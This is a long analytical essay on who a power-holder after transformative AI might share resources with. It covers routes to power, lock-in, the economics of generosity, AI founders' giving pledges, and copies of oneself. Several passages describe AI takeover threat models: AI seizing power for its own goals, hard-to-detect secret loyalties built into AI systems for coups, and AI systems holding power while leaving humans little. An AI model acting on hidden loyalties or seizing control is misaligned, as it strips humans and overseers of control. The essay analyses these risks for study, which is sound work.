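# Who would receive resources from a powerful actor after transformative AI: copies, family and friends, the like-minded, or everyone

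## Who might hold the power, and what they could share out

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some researchers think it could leave one person, a small group or an AI system (a "power-holder") able to direct a large share of all future resources. The power-holder would have to decide who gets these resources, and might give them to copies of itself, its family and friends, people with a similar outlook, or everyone. The decision would depend partly on the power-holder's character and partly on how far other people want the things it wants.

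*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. By that measure, the world still has many centres of power, and no single actor dominates. No country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on global problems. But *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop, predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the following decade than the industrial revolution had.

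### How control could pass to a few

Rulers, even dictators, have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to tax, and any of these groups can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI could remove this limit by letting a leader replace these people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. They also worry that someone might build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems, and that a few people might gain exclusive access to the capabilities most useful in a coup.

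The post that announced the report, *AI-enabled coups* (2025), compares such coups with the older worry about AI takeover. In both cases, people develop superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. In a takeover, the AI has its own goals and seizes power for itself, while in a coup it seizes power for a small group that controls it. The report is about seizing a single country, but it suggests that someone who wanted the whole world might do best to start with the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI.

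The same dependence on people could also fade without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they could not run without human participation. Once machines do the work better, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Decision-makers who try to keep humans involved lose out to those who do not, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. In one version that Rose Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, elections continue and the candidate who promises the best material benefits wins. People go along because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what the public hears.

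Norway is some evidence against the gloomier form of this argument. Oil has given its government a large income for decades, making it less dependent on taxing workers, yet the country has remained a democracy and shares its wealth widely. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians as soldiers, nurses and clerks, a need that full automation would remove.

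A company might also get ahead of every government. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that the leading AI companies are only a few months apart. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a lead of a few months could turn into a vast lead in capability, and police forces and armies might then have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI. By default, the AI would follow the wishes of the chief executive or of the company's governing structure, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, and a chief executive might outwit the board or start ignoring it. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that governments would nationalise the companies in part or in full. That would move the power to the executive branch without dispersing it.

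The pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates how likely these routes are in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November post for Forethought's newsletter. Nonplus sees a roughly 23% chance that control of the future will pass to a group of 24 people or fewer. The estimate rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader takes control add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government, which can see the threat growing and has the means to stop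 it.

These numbers are largely intuition. According to nonplus, the ranges are wide, and the method mixes gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can make the guesses consistent with one another but not better informed. The 23% also applies only if the two assumptions both hold. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that would get only about 12%, and would then have to add the futures in which alignment fails and AI systems hold the power themselves. If the estimate is right about the routes to power, a human power-holder would most likely be a president or an autocrat, and people who win power in those ways may not have typical characters.

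*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats it as likely that AI systems will hold the power if AI development stays on its present course. The AI systems in this scenario care slightly about human welfare. They keep nearly everything and leave humanity a small share, on which people could still live very well.

### How much there would be to divide

Today's fortunes give a low estimate of what a power-holder could share out. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and the three richest men have a combined wealth of around $1 trillion. Giving each of those 800 million people another $3 a day would cost a little under $900 billion a year, so the three fortunes would cover it for just over a year. A power-holder with most of an automated economy could pay that amount every year indefinitely from a small part of its income.

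At the upper end, the resources to share out include other galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg for its figure of about 4 billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could reach and colonise. The accelerating expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach. Gravity holds clusters of galaxies together against that expansion, so colonists within one cluster could stay in contact even after trillions of years. Alien civilisations might claim some of the reachable galaxies.

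Four billion galaxies shared among roughly 8 billion people would come to one galaxy for every two people. A power-holder who gave away only a millionth of them would still give away 4,000 galaxies, so a share that looks tiny can be enormous in absolute terms. A small share would still limit its recipients, because a given amount of matter supports only so much computation and usable resources run out in the very distant future. A civilisation with a tiny fraction of the total must therefore stay smaller or end sooner than one with half. How much that matters depends on whether preferences are saturating, with each further unit of resources adding less value than the last, or linear, with twice the resources always twice as good.

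An early decision about how to share resources might also be final. Past regimes stopped pursuing their aims because rulers died, subordinates rebelled, foreigners intervened or society changed around them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove these causes. An institution could store its founders' values as a digital mind able to judge new cases, and use error correction and many scattered copies to keep that mind intact. AI systems would do the work that once needed human officials. To stop its values from drifting, the institution could consult a copy of the mind reset to its original state for each important decision, or have many copies judge separately and follow the majority. If it also had uncontested military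 and economic dominance, it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless it met a stronger alien civilisation.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. Perhaps almost nobody would set up an institution that they could not later change. But the world's values might still become permanent by default, without much effort, if technology were mature, nobody died of old age and AI obeyed any goal it was given. 80,000 Hours also expects that people who gained power through AI would probably use it to entrench themselves. Lock-in could be good or bad for potential recipients, since a guaranteed share for everyone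 could last as long as a refusal to share.

### Caring, agreeing and being alike

What a power-holder would do with such wealth depends a good deal on value-sharing, which is how far other people want the same outcomes as the power-holder. Value-sharing is different from caring about someone, which means wanting that person's life to go well, and from being alike in character. People can agree on outcomes without affection or likeness, and they can have either of those without agreeing.

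Two egoists with exactly the same character, each of whom wants the galaxy for himself, would disagree about every way of dividing it, because a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. Their preferences are indexical, meaning that they refer to the person who holds them. "That I should live well" therefore means a different outcome for each person who wants it. But people who want nobody to die of malaria all want the same outcome, so they don't disagree about it, however different they are in other ways.

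The opposite can happen in families. A mother may love a son whose politics she detests. She would gladly buy him a house but would hate to see him give the money to his party. Two conservationists who cannot stand each other may want to save the same forest, and either would rather the other controlled it than a logging company.

Whether a copy is an ally or a competitor depends on what the original wants. A copy is a mind that begins with the same memories and character as the original, such as a brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of one person's brain) or another running instance of the same AI. If an AI system wants the world to contain as many proved theorems as possible, its copy wants exactly the same outcome and is an ally. But if the AI wants its own instance to keep running, the copy competes with it for the same computers, unless the original also cares about its copies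 or counts their survival as its own.

People with different values need not be in conflict. Two sets of values are resource-compatible when the same resources can largely satisfy both. For example, if one person wants music to flourish and another wants people to live without pain, a city of healthy musicians would please them both. If the second person instead wanted the city's land left as wilderness, the two would have to divide the land between them.

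### Beneficiaries, stewards and the four classes of recipient

Recipients can be beneficiaries, who get resources for their own benefit, or stewards, who get them because they will use them as the giver wants. One way to tell them apart is to ask how the giver would feel if the recipient spent everything on comfortable living. A father who provided for his daughter would be content, but a donor who endowed a cancer laboratory would feel cheated if its director did this. One person can be both, such as a daughter who inherits a house and responsibility for running the family's charity.

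AI may greatly reduce the need for human stewards. Finnveden and colleagues observe that people today can delegate tasks only to other humans, whose goals often differ from their own. Most humans will always have other desires, such as survival or status, whereas developers who understood AI well enough could build systems that pursue the intended goal more single-mindedly. A dictator now rewards loyal lieutenants partly because somebody has to do the work. Aligned AI would mostly remove that reason, so any resources people received would come mainly because the power-holder wanted them to benefit. The main exception would be a power-holder who was unsure what to aim for in the long run and trusted certain people to work it out.

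The possible recipients fall into four classes, from narrowest to widest: copies of the power-holder, family and friends, people with similar outlooks, and everyone. "Narrow" refers to the variety of minds in a class rather than their number, since a power-holder could in principle run billions of copies. The classes overlap, because a friend or a copy may also be like-minded. The obvious reasons to give are affection for family and agreement with the like-minded. Most strangers have neither tie, so a gift to everyone needs another motive, such as general benevolence, a sense of fairness or a bargain. It is also unclear whether "everyone" includes animals, AI systems and people not yet born.

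Some spending has no recipient in the ordinary sense. An idiosyncratic good is something that only one actor, or very few, values for its own sake, such as a galaxy-sized monument to one person's pet. A consensus good is something nearly everyone values at least a little, and freedom from agony comes close to being one. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as the survival of a threatened species. Each of them may hope that somebody else will pay. Some actors might have a fixed-share preference, which means they would spend a constant fraction of their resources on each kind of good, whatever their wealth or the price. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to strangers, and did the same with 4 billion galaxies, would give strangers 400 million galaxies.

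## How much an actor would keep for itself

How generous a powerful actor would be depends partly on how much it could use for itself. If it could use very little, it might leave nearly everything to others. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out this argument from abundance but accept it only in part.

### The argument from abundance

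The argument has three premises. The first is that people's wants for themselves saturate quickly. A second house adds less to most people's lives than the first did, and a tenth adds hardly anything. The second premise is that concern for others saturates slowly or not at all. Someone who wants children not to die of malaria has about as much reason to save the thousandth child as the first, because the thousandth has just as much to lose. The third premise is that the budget is vast. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the people who make society's decisions after AGI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today.

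An actor with such a budget would buy comfort first. At some point a little more comfort would be worth less to it than a little more help for others, and it would spend the rest on helping them. Even an actor that cared only weakly about others would therefore spend nearly the whole budget on them.

### A worked example

Suppose an actor divides its budget between its own consumption, x, and spending on others, g. Suppose also that its utility, a number that is higher the more it likes an outcome, is

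ln(x) + kg

The first term is the natural logarithm of x, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Going from 1 million to 2 million is worth the same as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The second term is linear, and k measures how much the actor cares about others.

When the actor consumes x units itself, one more unit adds 1/x to its utility, so each extra unit adds less than the last. Giving a unit to others always adds k. The actor therefore spends on itself until x reaches 1/k, where the two gains are equal, and gives away the rest. If k is 0.000001 and the budget is 10^15 units, it keeps a million units, or one billionth of the budget.

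An actor whose budget is less than 1/k keeps all of it. If the units are dollars a year, someone with the same k and an income of $100,000 would give nothing, and someone with an income of $2 million would give half. So most people giving little to strangers does not refute the argument, because they may not be rich enough yet.

The result barely depends on how much the actor cares. If k were a thousand times smaller, the actor would keep a billion and still give away 99.9999% of the budget. It would keep everything only if k were 10^-15 or less.

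How quickly the actor's own wants saturate matters far more. In the example, the value of one more unit of consumption is inversely proportional to x. If it were inversely proportional to the square root of x, with k still at 0.000001, the actor would keep 10^12, a thousandth of the budget. If it were inversely proportional to x to the power 0.4, the actor would keep the entire 10^15 and give nothing, though its concern for others had not changed. Economists who study ordinary consumption usually assume a power of 1 or more, but nobody has measured how much a person would value consumption on the scale of galaxies.

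### When concern for others saturates too

The premise about others may also be wrong. Many people who give feel that they have done their part once they have given a certain amount, and care less about the next gift. If concern for others saturates at the same rate as the actor's own wants, utility might be

a ln(x) + (1−a) ln(g)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. One more unit of consumption now adds a/x, and one more unit for others adds (1−a)/g. These are equal when the actor keeps exactly the fraction a of its budget, however large the budget is. This is the fixed-share preference, and it removes the effect of abundance altogether. The table compares an actor of this kind, with a at 0.9, to the actor in the first example.

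| Budget | Kept under ln(x) + kg, with k = 0.000001 | Kept under a fixed share, with a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 (all of it) | 90,000 (90%) |
| 2 million | 1 million (50%) | 1.8 million (90%) |
| 1 billion | 1 million (0.1%) | 900 million (90%) |
| 10^15 | 1 million (a billionth) | 9 × 10^14 (90%) |

The two actors also respond differently to the price of helping people. If AI made helping ten times cheaper, the fixed-share actor would spend the same amount on others, who would get ten times as much help. The actor in the first example would cut its own consumption from a million to 100,000, because each unit it gave up would do ten times as much good.

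If an actor with $10^15 a year gave away a tenth of it, each of 8 billion people could still receive $12,500 a year, though the actor would keep nine times as much as everyone else received combined.

### Wants that never run out

MacAskill and Moorhouse object mainly to the premise that people's wants for themselves are quickly satisfied. They point out that someone could coherently value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want twice as many blissful copies of themselves. Some people might collect galaxies just to own them. Others might want ever more shrines to themselves, knowing that the shrines benefit nobody else, or more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has.

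Suppose the actor in the first example also wants shrines, so that its utility is ln(x) + mz + kg, where z is its spending on shrines and m is how much it cares about them. Utility is linear in both shrines and help for others, so whichever has the larger weight gets everything left over after comfort. If k is 0.000001 and m is 0.0000011, the actor spends about 909,000 on comfort, the rest of its 10^15 on shrines, and nothing on other people, even though it cares about other people almost as much as it cares about shrines. If the two weights were swapped, other people would get nearly everything.

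People torn between two causes usually give something to each, which suggests that few human preferences are exactly linear. But the essay's conclusion requires only that some preferences saturate more slowly than others. If someone deliberately decides how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of them will go to whichever of that person's preferences saturates most slowly. The argument does not show that this preference will be altruistic.

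A selfish wish to live longer probably would not require a galaxy, at least for a single person of roughly human size. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping one going for a trillion years would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about eight millionths of a second. Even if the food supply, the machinery and a very comfortable house multiplied that a billion times, the total would be only a few hours of the Sun's output. To use up a galaxy, someone seeking bliss would have to become an enormous mind or a great many minds, and many people would not want that.

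If an actor wants to be ahead of others, how much it keeps depends on how much they have. A power-holder without serious rivals could outdo everyone with a small part of its wealth. But it could also stay ahead by keeping everyone else poor, and then any gift would reduce its lead as well as its resources. Fear could also lead an actor to keep a large share. A ruler who felt safe only with more resources than everyone else combined would keep more than half, whether there was one planet to divide or 4 billion galaxies.

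The preference that saturates most slowly might also be neither selfish nor kind. A believer might want as much of the universe as possible to worship a particular god, and an environmentalist might want as much of it as possible left wild. Neither would be keeping these resources for personal use, but other people would not receive them either.

People with unlimited wants might be more likely to win power. Someone who would be satisfied with a modest fortune has little personal reason to fight for a galaxy, so the people who try hardest to control everything probably include an unusual number who want something without limit, whether glory, the spread of an ideology or the relief of suffering.

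### What billionaires give

The very rich provide a partial test, since they can already buy more comfort than they could use. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total wealth of the world's billionaires at around $16 trillion. If it earned 5% a year after inflation, it would bring in $800 billion a year without shrinking. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year to charity, or around 6% of that income and 0.3% of their wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse also find very little correlation today between how rich people are and the proportion they give, and suggest that within rich countries the correlation might even be negative. They take this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not greatly raise the share people spend on others, especially if technology gives them new ways to spend it on themselves.

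Those figures are from August 2025, and the more recent giving of the richest man, Elon Musk, is proportionally lower. *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week* (Tronco 2026) reports that his foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025. Forbes estimated his fortune at about $812 billion in November 2026, so at the same assumed return he gave about 1% of a year's income. More than $310 million of the money went to another nonprofit that Musk had founded, to run a school in Texas, and $20 million went to a charitable fund over which he has advisory control. Less than $70 million went to everyone else. Even counting what Musk has put into the foundation, which holds about $16 billion, his giving comes to only 2% of his fortune.

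A single year's giving is consistent with either preference model. Someone who gives away 1% of a $40 billion income might prefer to keep a fixed 99% of any income (a = 0.99), or might have the utility ln(x) + kg, with k at about one in 40 billion. If that income rose to $10^15 a year, several times what the whole world produces today, the fixed-share giver would give away $10 trillion, or $1,250 for each of 8 billion people. The other would still keep about $40 billion and give away the rest, about $125,000 per person.

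What people do as they get richer is more informative. Once an actor with the utility ln(x) + kg starts giving, it gives away every further dollar it gets. Musk does not fit this pattern. In 2012 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of one's wealth during life or by will. According to Tronco, he gave roughly $1.4 billion from 2021 through 2024, while his net worth grew by hundreds of billions.

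Musk may be planning to give later. Billionaires keep most of what they don't give away invested rather than spending it, and his wealth is mostly SpaceX and Tesla stock. The 6% figure therefore covers only what they have given so far, and some will leave the rest to charity when they die. But a power-holder who might never die could put off giving forever.

Giving money away well is also hard work, as Musk has said, and capable AI would make it much easier. If the difficulty is why billionaires don't give more, a power-holder with such AI would give more than they do. But some giving today is meant to lower the donor's taxes or improve their reputation, and someone who controlled most of the world's resources would need to do neither.

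The 6% is also an average across thousands of people, and a power-holder might be one person who is far above or below it. Nobody has observed how a person behaves with a million times a billionaire's wealth. Still, the figures weaken the claim that great wealth by itself makes people generous.

### What people enriched by AI have promised

Some people who made fortunes from AI have promised to give away far more than 6%. In January 2026 the seven cofounders of the AI company Anthropic pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated at the time that each was worth about $3.7 billion (reported in Fortune, 2026). In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, which made the pledge worth $112 billion. That is more than twice what MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate all the world's billionaires give in a year.

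Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pledge in an essay about the risks of AI. He argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and he worried that concentrated wealth could "break society". The first reason is moral and the second is practical, so a ruler with nothing to fear from a broken society would have only the moral one.

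The founders pledged a fixed share, 80%, and did not change it as their stakes grew. At the November price, the unpledged 20% is worth about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. Each founder could therefore fulfill the pledge and still have slightly more than their entire estimated fortune in January. If their wants had already saturated by January, the argument from abundance implies that they would pledge all of the increase. They may have chosen 80% because a round percentage is easy to announce, and nothing stops them from giving more.

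Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) that Anthropic describes the pledges in its stock-market filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled how much they will give, when, or to whom.

Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns, but it has not said when the fund will start to pay out. Separately, about half of its staff take part in a donation programme in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each share pledged by newer ones. According to Canelakes, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring in another $53 billion or so from the company. The match makes it hard to tell how altruistic the employees are, because a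 longer-serving employee gives up only one share for every four that go to charity.

Others with AI fortunes have promised smaller shares of them. Musk, whose company SpaceX bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, promised in October to give SpaceX shares worth $10.5 billion to children in the United States. That would leave him with $898.5 billion (Florou 2026, *Ο «καλός» Έλον Μασκ*), so he promised a little over 1% of what he had.

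The total could still be large by philanthropic standards. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If it all came from billionaires, and their wealth had not grown since 2025, it would raise the 6% to about 11%. Both assumptions inflate the increase, since many of the donors are not billionaires and AI has made the rich much richer.

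### What they have given so far

Little of this money had reached charities by late November 2026. Anthropic had committed $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 had gone to a food bank and three other local causes. The $40 million it had given to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was political spending. In July, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reported a collective gift from AI workers to improve the lives of chickens, pigs and other farmed animals. That gift is some evidence of concern for beings who can offer nothing in return, but it is less than a five-hundredth of what Anthropic's employees alone have pledged.

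Anthropic's shares had been trading for only a few days, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of theirs until spring 2027, so the delay is not evidence of bad faith. The founders may have to wait until November 2027, though they could get access to some of their shares after about six months. The money could take even longer to reach charities, because employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, which let the donor recommend grants but have no deadline for paying the money out. Past fortunes suggest that some of the promised money will never arrive. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by Pollard, thinks that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of urgency around AI to make these donors move faster.

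Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have done more than make a pledge. They invested early in Anthropic, and in 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. Coefficient Giving, the funder they set up, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes such as global health, animal welfare and AI safety. So some very rich people do behave much as the argument from abundance would lead us to expect.

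But Moskovitz and Tuna were committed to philanthropy long before Anthropic made anyone rich. Amodei and his cofounder Jared Kaplan had also talked about which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students with no money to give. Wealth let these people act on a concern they already had, which fits the argument, but a president or an autocrat who took control of an AI-run economy might have no history of such concern.

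An actor could also give away most of its wealth and keep its power. Anthropic's founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a jointly owned company, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board. A founder who gave away 98% of their shares would still have a say in how the jointly owned company votes, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Similarly, a powerful actor could give away most of the galaxies but keep the armed forces, which would let it take the galaxies back.

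## Giving resources to copies of oneself

A person who could make copies of themselves might use a whole galaxy's resources, which one person could hardly do alone. Whether this would amount to keeping the galaxy or giving it away depends on whether the copies count as the original or as other people. An actor might make copies to survive, to create more lives like its own, to have its wishes carried out by someone it trusts, or out of vanity. Some of these motives could take up a galaxy's resources, while others might require only a few stored copies.

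### What would count as a copy

A brain emulation would have its original's memories and character only if the scan of the brain captured enough detail. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a technical roadmap whose estimates suggested that emulation might be feasible by the middle of this century. A simulated person might be an emulation living in a virtual world, or a reconstruction of someone from records of their life. A reconstruction would be a copy only to the extent that the records were complete. Similarly, an AI trained on a person's letters and recordings might answer their mail convincingly but would lack their memories of anything that nobody recorded.

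Instances of the same AI are the only copies on this list that exist today. Two instances of a language model run on the same weights (the numbers learned in training), but the instances begin to differ as soon as they process different text.

Copies of a digital mind would take few resources to make and run. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can be copied exactly and quickly, so a population of digital minds could grow exponentially until it ran short of hardware or energy. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people. A power-holder that controlled a galaxy could therefore use a tiny fraction of its resources to run more copies of itself than there are people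 alive today.

Easy copying would also make it hard to share resources equally. If every mind were entitled to the same amount, a power-holder could keep most of the total by copying itself faster than anyone else. Anyone writing a rule against this would have to decide whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, and Shulman and Bostrom think the answer may be unclear.

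### Copies as a way to survive

*Everything and More*, a philosophical article on the prospects of emulation, notes that some people see it as a route to immortality. Whether it could be one depends on whether being replicated counts as surviving, a question the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a teletransporter that records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body, and builds an exact replica on Mars out of new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the machine and feels as though it has made the journey. In a second version, a newer machine leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He can talk to his replica, who will go home to his family and take up his life. The replica is as exact as in the first version, but many readers doubt that it would be much comfort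 to the dying man.

In Parfit's fission case, surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant the halves into the bodies of his two identical brothers. Each half can support a full mental life, so two people wake up with the man's memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, most of us would say that the man had survived. When both work, he cannot be both people, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet it seems absurd to call this outcome as bad as death when it differs from the single transplant only in that the second operation also succeeded.

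Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is relation R, not personal identity. He defined relation R as psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity of overlapping chains of these links. A person can stand in relation R to two future people at once. If Parfit is right, an egoist who is about to be copied has as much reason to provide for each copy as most people have to save for their own old age.

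An egoist has less reason to provide for a copy that already exists. Suppose Anna copies herself at breakfast. By lunchtime she and the copy share a past, but neither will ever have the other's new experiences. Shulman distinguishes between copy-descendants, who will develop out of someone, and copy-siblings, who came from the same original. The two women at lunch are both copy-descendants of Anna as she was before the copying, and they are copy-siblings of each other.

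How much someone cares about a copy may depend on how long the two have been apart. Parfit thought the dying man on Earth had little to regret, because his replica shared everything except his last few days. Shulman notes that someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity might see being replaced by a copy made last night as no worse than forgetting a night out. But a copy made forty years ago has forty years of separate memories. A power-holder who lived for millions of years would have spent almost all that time apart from its early copies, so concern based on psychological similarity would fade unless the copies kept merging or resetting.

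Other philosophers' views have different implications for the egoist. Eric Olson argues that people are animals, and an emulation on a computer is not the animal that was scanned. An egoist who agrees has no more reason to fund the emulation than to fund a stranger. If a person is a soul, as Richard Swinburne thinks, at most one copy could be the original, and no test could show which. Robert Nozick proposed that a person continues as whoever is their closest continuer, provided there is no tie. An egoist who cared only about identity in Nozick's sense might pay for one backup but would also pay to prevent a second, since if two continuers were equally close, neither would be the original. David Lewis held that when one person seems to split into two, there were two people all along, who shared a body until the split. On that view each of them survives, and planning for both makes sense.

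Philosophers remain divided over whether the traveller survives teletransportation. According to Shulman, more than a third of those surveyed in 2009 accepted or leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. When David Bourget and David Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020, 35% chose survival and 40% death. On replacing a brain with a digital emulation, which is closer to what a power-holder would do, 27% chose survival and 54% death. Ordinary people may find duplication less puzzling. In Sara Weaver and John Turri's experiments in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), participants consistently judged that the same person was in two places at once. Neither the surveys nor the experiments measured what people would give up for a duplicate, and a person can believe that they would survive as a copy without wanting to give the copy resources.

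Even an egoist who was sure of surviving as a copy would need only a few copies. If each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given century, and the copies are far enough apart for the risks to be independent, the chance of losing three copies in the same century is one in a million. The copies could stay switched off until needed, so an egoist who wanted only to survive would take almost nothing from anyone else. An egoist would want a galaxy full of copies only if it counted each copy's happiness as its own and had the unlimited appetite for bliss described earlier.

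### Wanting more lives like one's own

An actor might also want copies for their own sake, because it thinks its life is good and that the universe would be better with more lives like its own. This motive sets no obvious limit on the number of copies, and it could apply even if the actor would not survive as its copies.

If an actor would be equally pleased with just as many equally good lives that were nothing like its own, it is simply benevolent, and copying itself would be a poor way to act on that. Shulman and Bostrom expect that engineered minds could get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources, for instance because boredom would not wear down their pleasures. The actor's own mind is very unlikely to be the best possible one for this purpose. If the actor still insists on copies of itself, the copies are an idiosyncratic good, which hardly anyone else would spend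 resources on.

The thousandth copy might not be worth as much as the first. Some people doubt that exact duplicates add anything, because if two brains have precisely the same experience, perhaps there is only one experience, occurring in two places. Nick Bostrom argued against this in *Quantity of Experience* (2006). In a large enough universe, every possible state of a human brain probably already occurs somewhere. If duplicates did not count, hurting someone would add no pain to the world, because the same pain would already exist elsewhere. Most people would reject that conclusion, which suggests that a duplicate experience does add pain or pleasure to the world.

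But a second copy of a person could add value without adding as much as the first. MacAskill defends this position in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). He asks the reader to compare a world of wonderful and very different lives with an equally large world in which everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the varied world. The uniform world has more total well-being, higher average well-being and perfect equality, so it is better according to nearly every standard theory. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better. He compares lives to works of art such as *David*, where the original was worth more than any replica and each further replica adds less value.

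A simplified version of his theory shows how steep the decline could be. It places nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid. Each happy experience spreads its well-being evenly over its own cell and the neighbouring ones, and a cell with x units of well-being is worth

x/(x+1)

which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Suppose a power-holder's favourite experience is in the middle of one side of the grid, where it reaches six cells, and each copy contributes six units, one to each cell. Then n copies are worth 6n/(n+1) in total. The first copy adds 3, and the thousandth adds about 0.000006, roughly 500,000 times less. No number of copies could bring the total to 6, whereas a world with every type of experience could approach 9.

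MacAskill's full theory is much more favourable to copies. He proposes that value rises almost in proportion to numbers until there are a great many near-duplicates. For example, if x in the x/(x+1) curve counted trillions of copies, the thousandth copy would be worth almost as much as the first, the trillionth a quarter as much, and the quadrillionth about a millionth as much. A power-holder who accepted this could make billions of copies before variety mattered much, though it would have reason to stop long before filling 4 billion galaxies.

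The theory also counts experiences rather than people. If one copy became a sailor and another a composer, they would soon have different experiences, and the second would add nearly as much value as the first. So the theory discourages repeating the same experiences more than it discourages making copies. An actor who wanted many copies could avoid most of the penalty by letting them develop differently, but they would then become less like the original.

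Whether variety is valuable in itself remains open. MacAskill considers whether we like it only because it helps us learn, or because we are unsure what is good and want to hedge, but he thinks neither explanation accounts for the whole intuition. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the theory could approve of sending infinitely many blissful people to eternal torment so that one person could eat a sweet, if the relevant kinds of bliss and torment were already saturated. MacAskill finds some of its implications for very bad worlds hard to accept. A power-holder also need not care about any theory of value, and one who simply wanted as many copies of themselves as possible would make no logical mistake.

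### Copies as trusted stewards

A power-holder might give copies resources to manage rather than enjoy. The main argument that copies would be unusually good at this comes from Shulman's paper on emulations. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argues that such groups would do better than emulations who wanted to go on living.

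Much of the advantage comes from deletion. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, base the next generation on the most successful, and delete the rest. Emulations who valued their own survival would try to escape. If competition drove wages down to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage in productivity would let the self-sacrificing groups undercut the others until the others could no longer afford to run.

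A power-holder could secure loyalty in a similar way, by testing one saved mind exhaustively. Every copy would start out with the motives that had passed the test. To keep those motives from changing, the power-holder could replace each copy after a short time with another from the same saved state. An army of such copies would also be frightening to face. In one of Shulman's examples, a country can destroy its enemy if it accepts retaliation that will kill 90% of its own inhabitants. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could regard the loss as routine because it could replace the dead with new copies.

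Shulman argues that people need not share any particular theory of identity to accept deletion this calmly. Some may agree with Parfit that little is lost if a close copy lives on. Others may think that deletion is death and accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Even an egoist could help to create a superorganism. If Anna is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other, and she could use training to instil that concern before she divides. Shulman's talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extended the argument from emulations to intelligent software in general.

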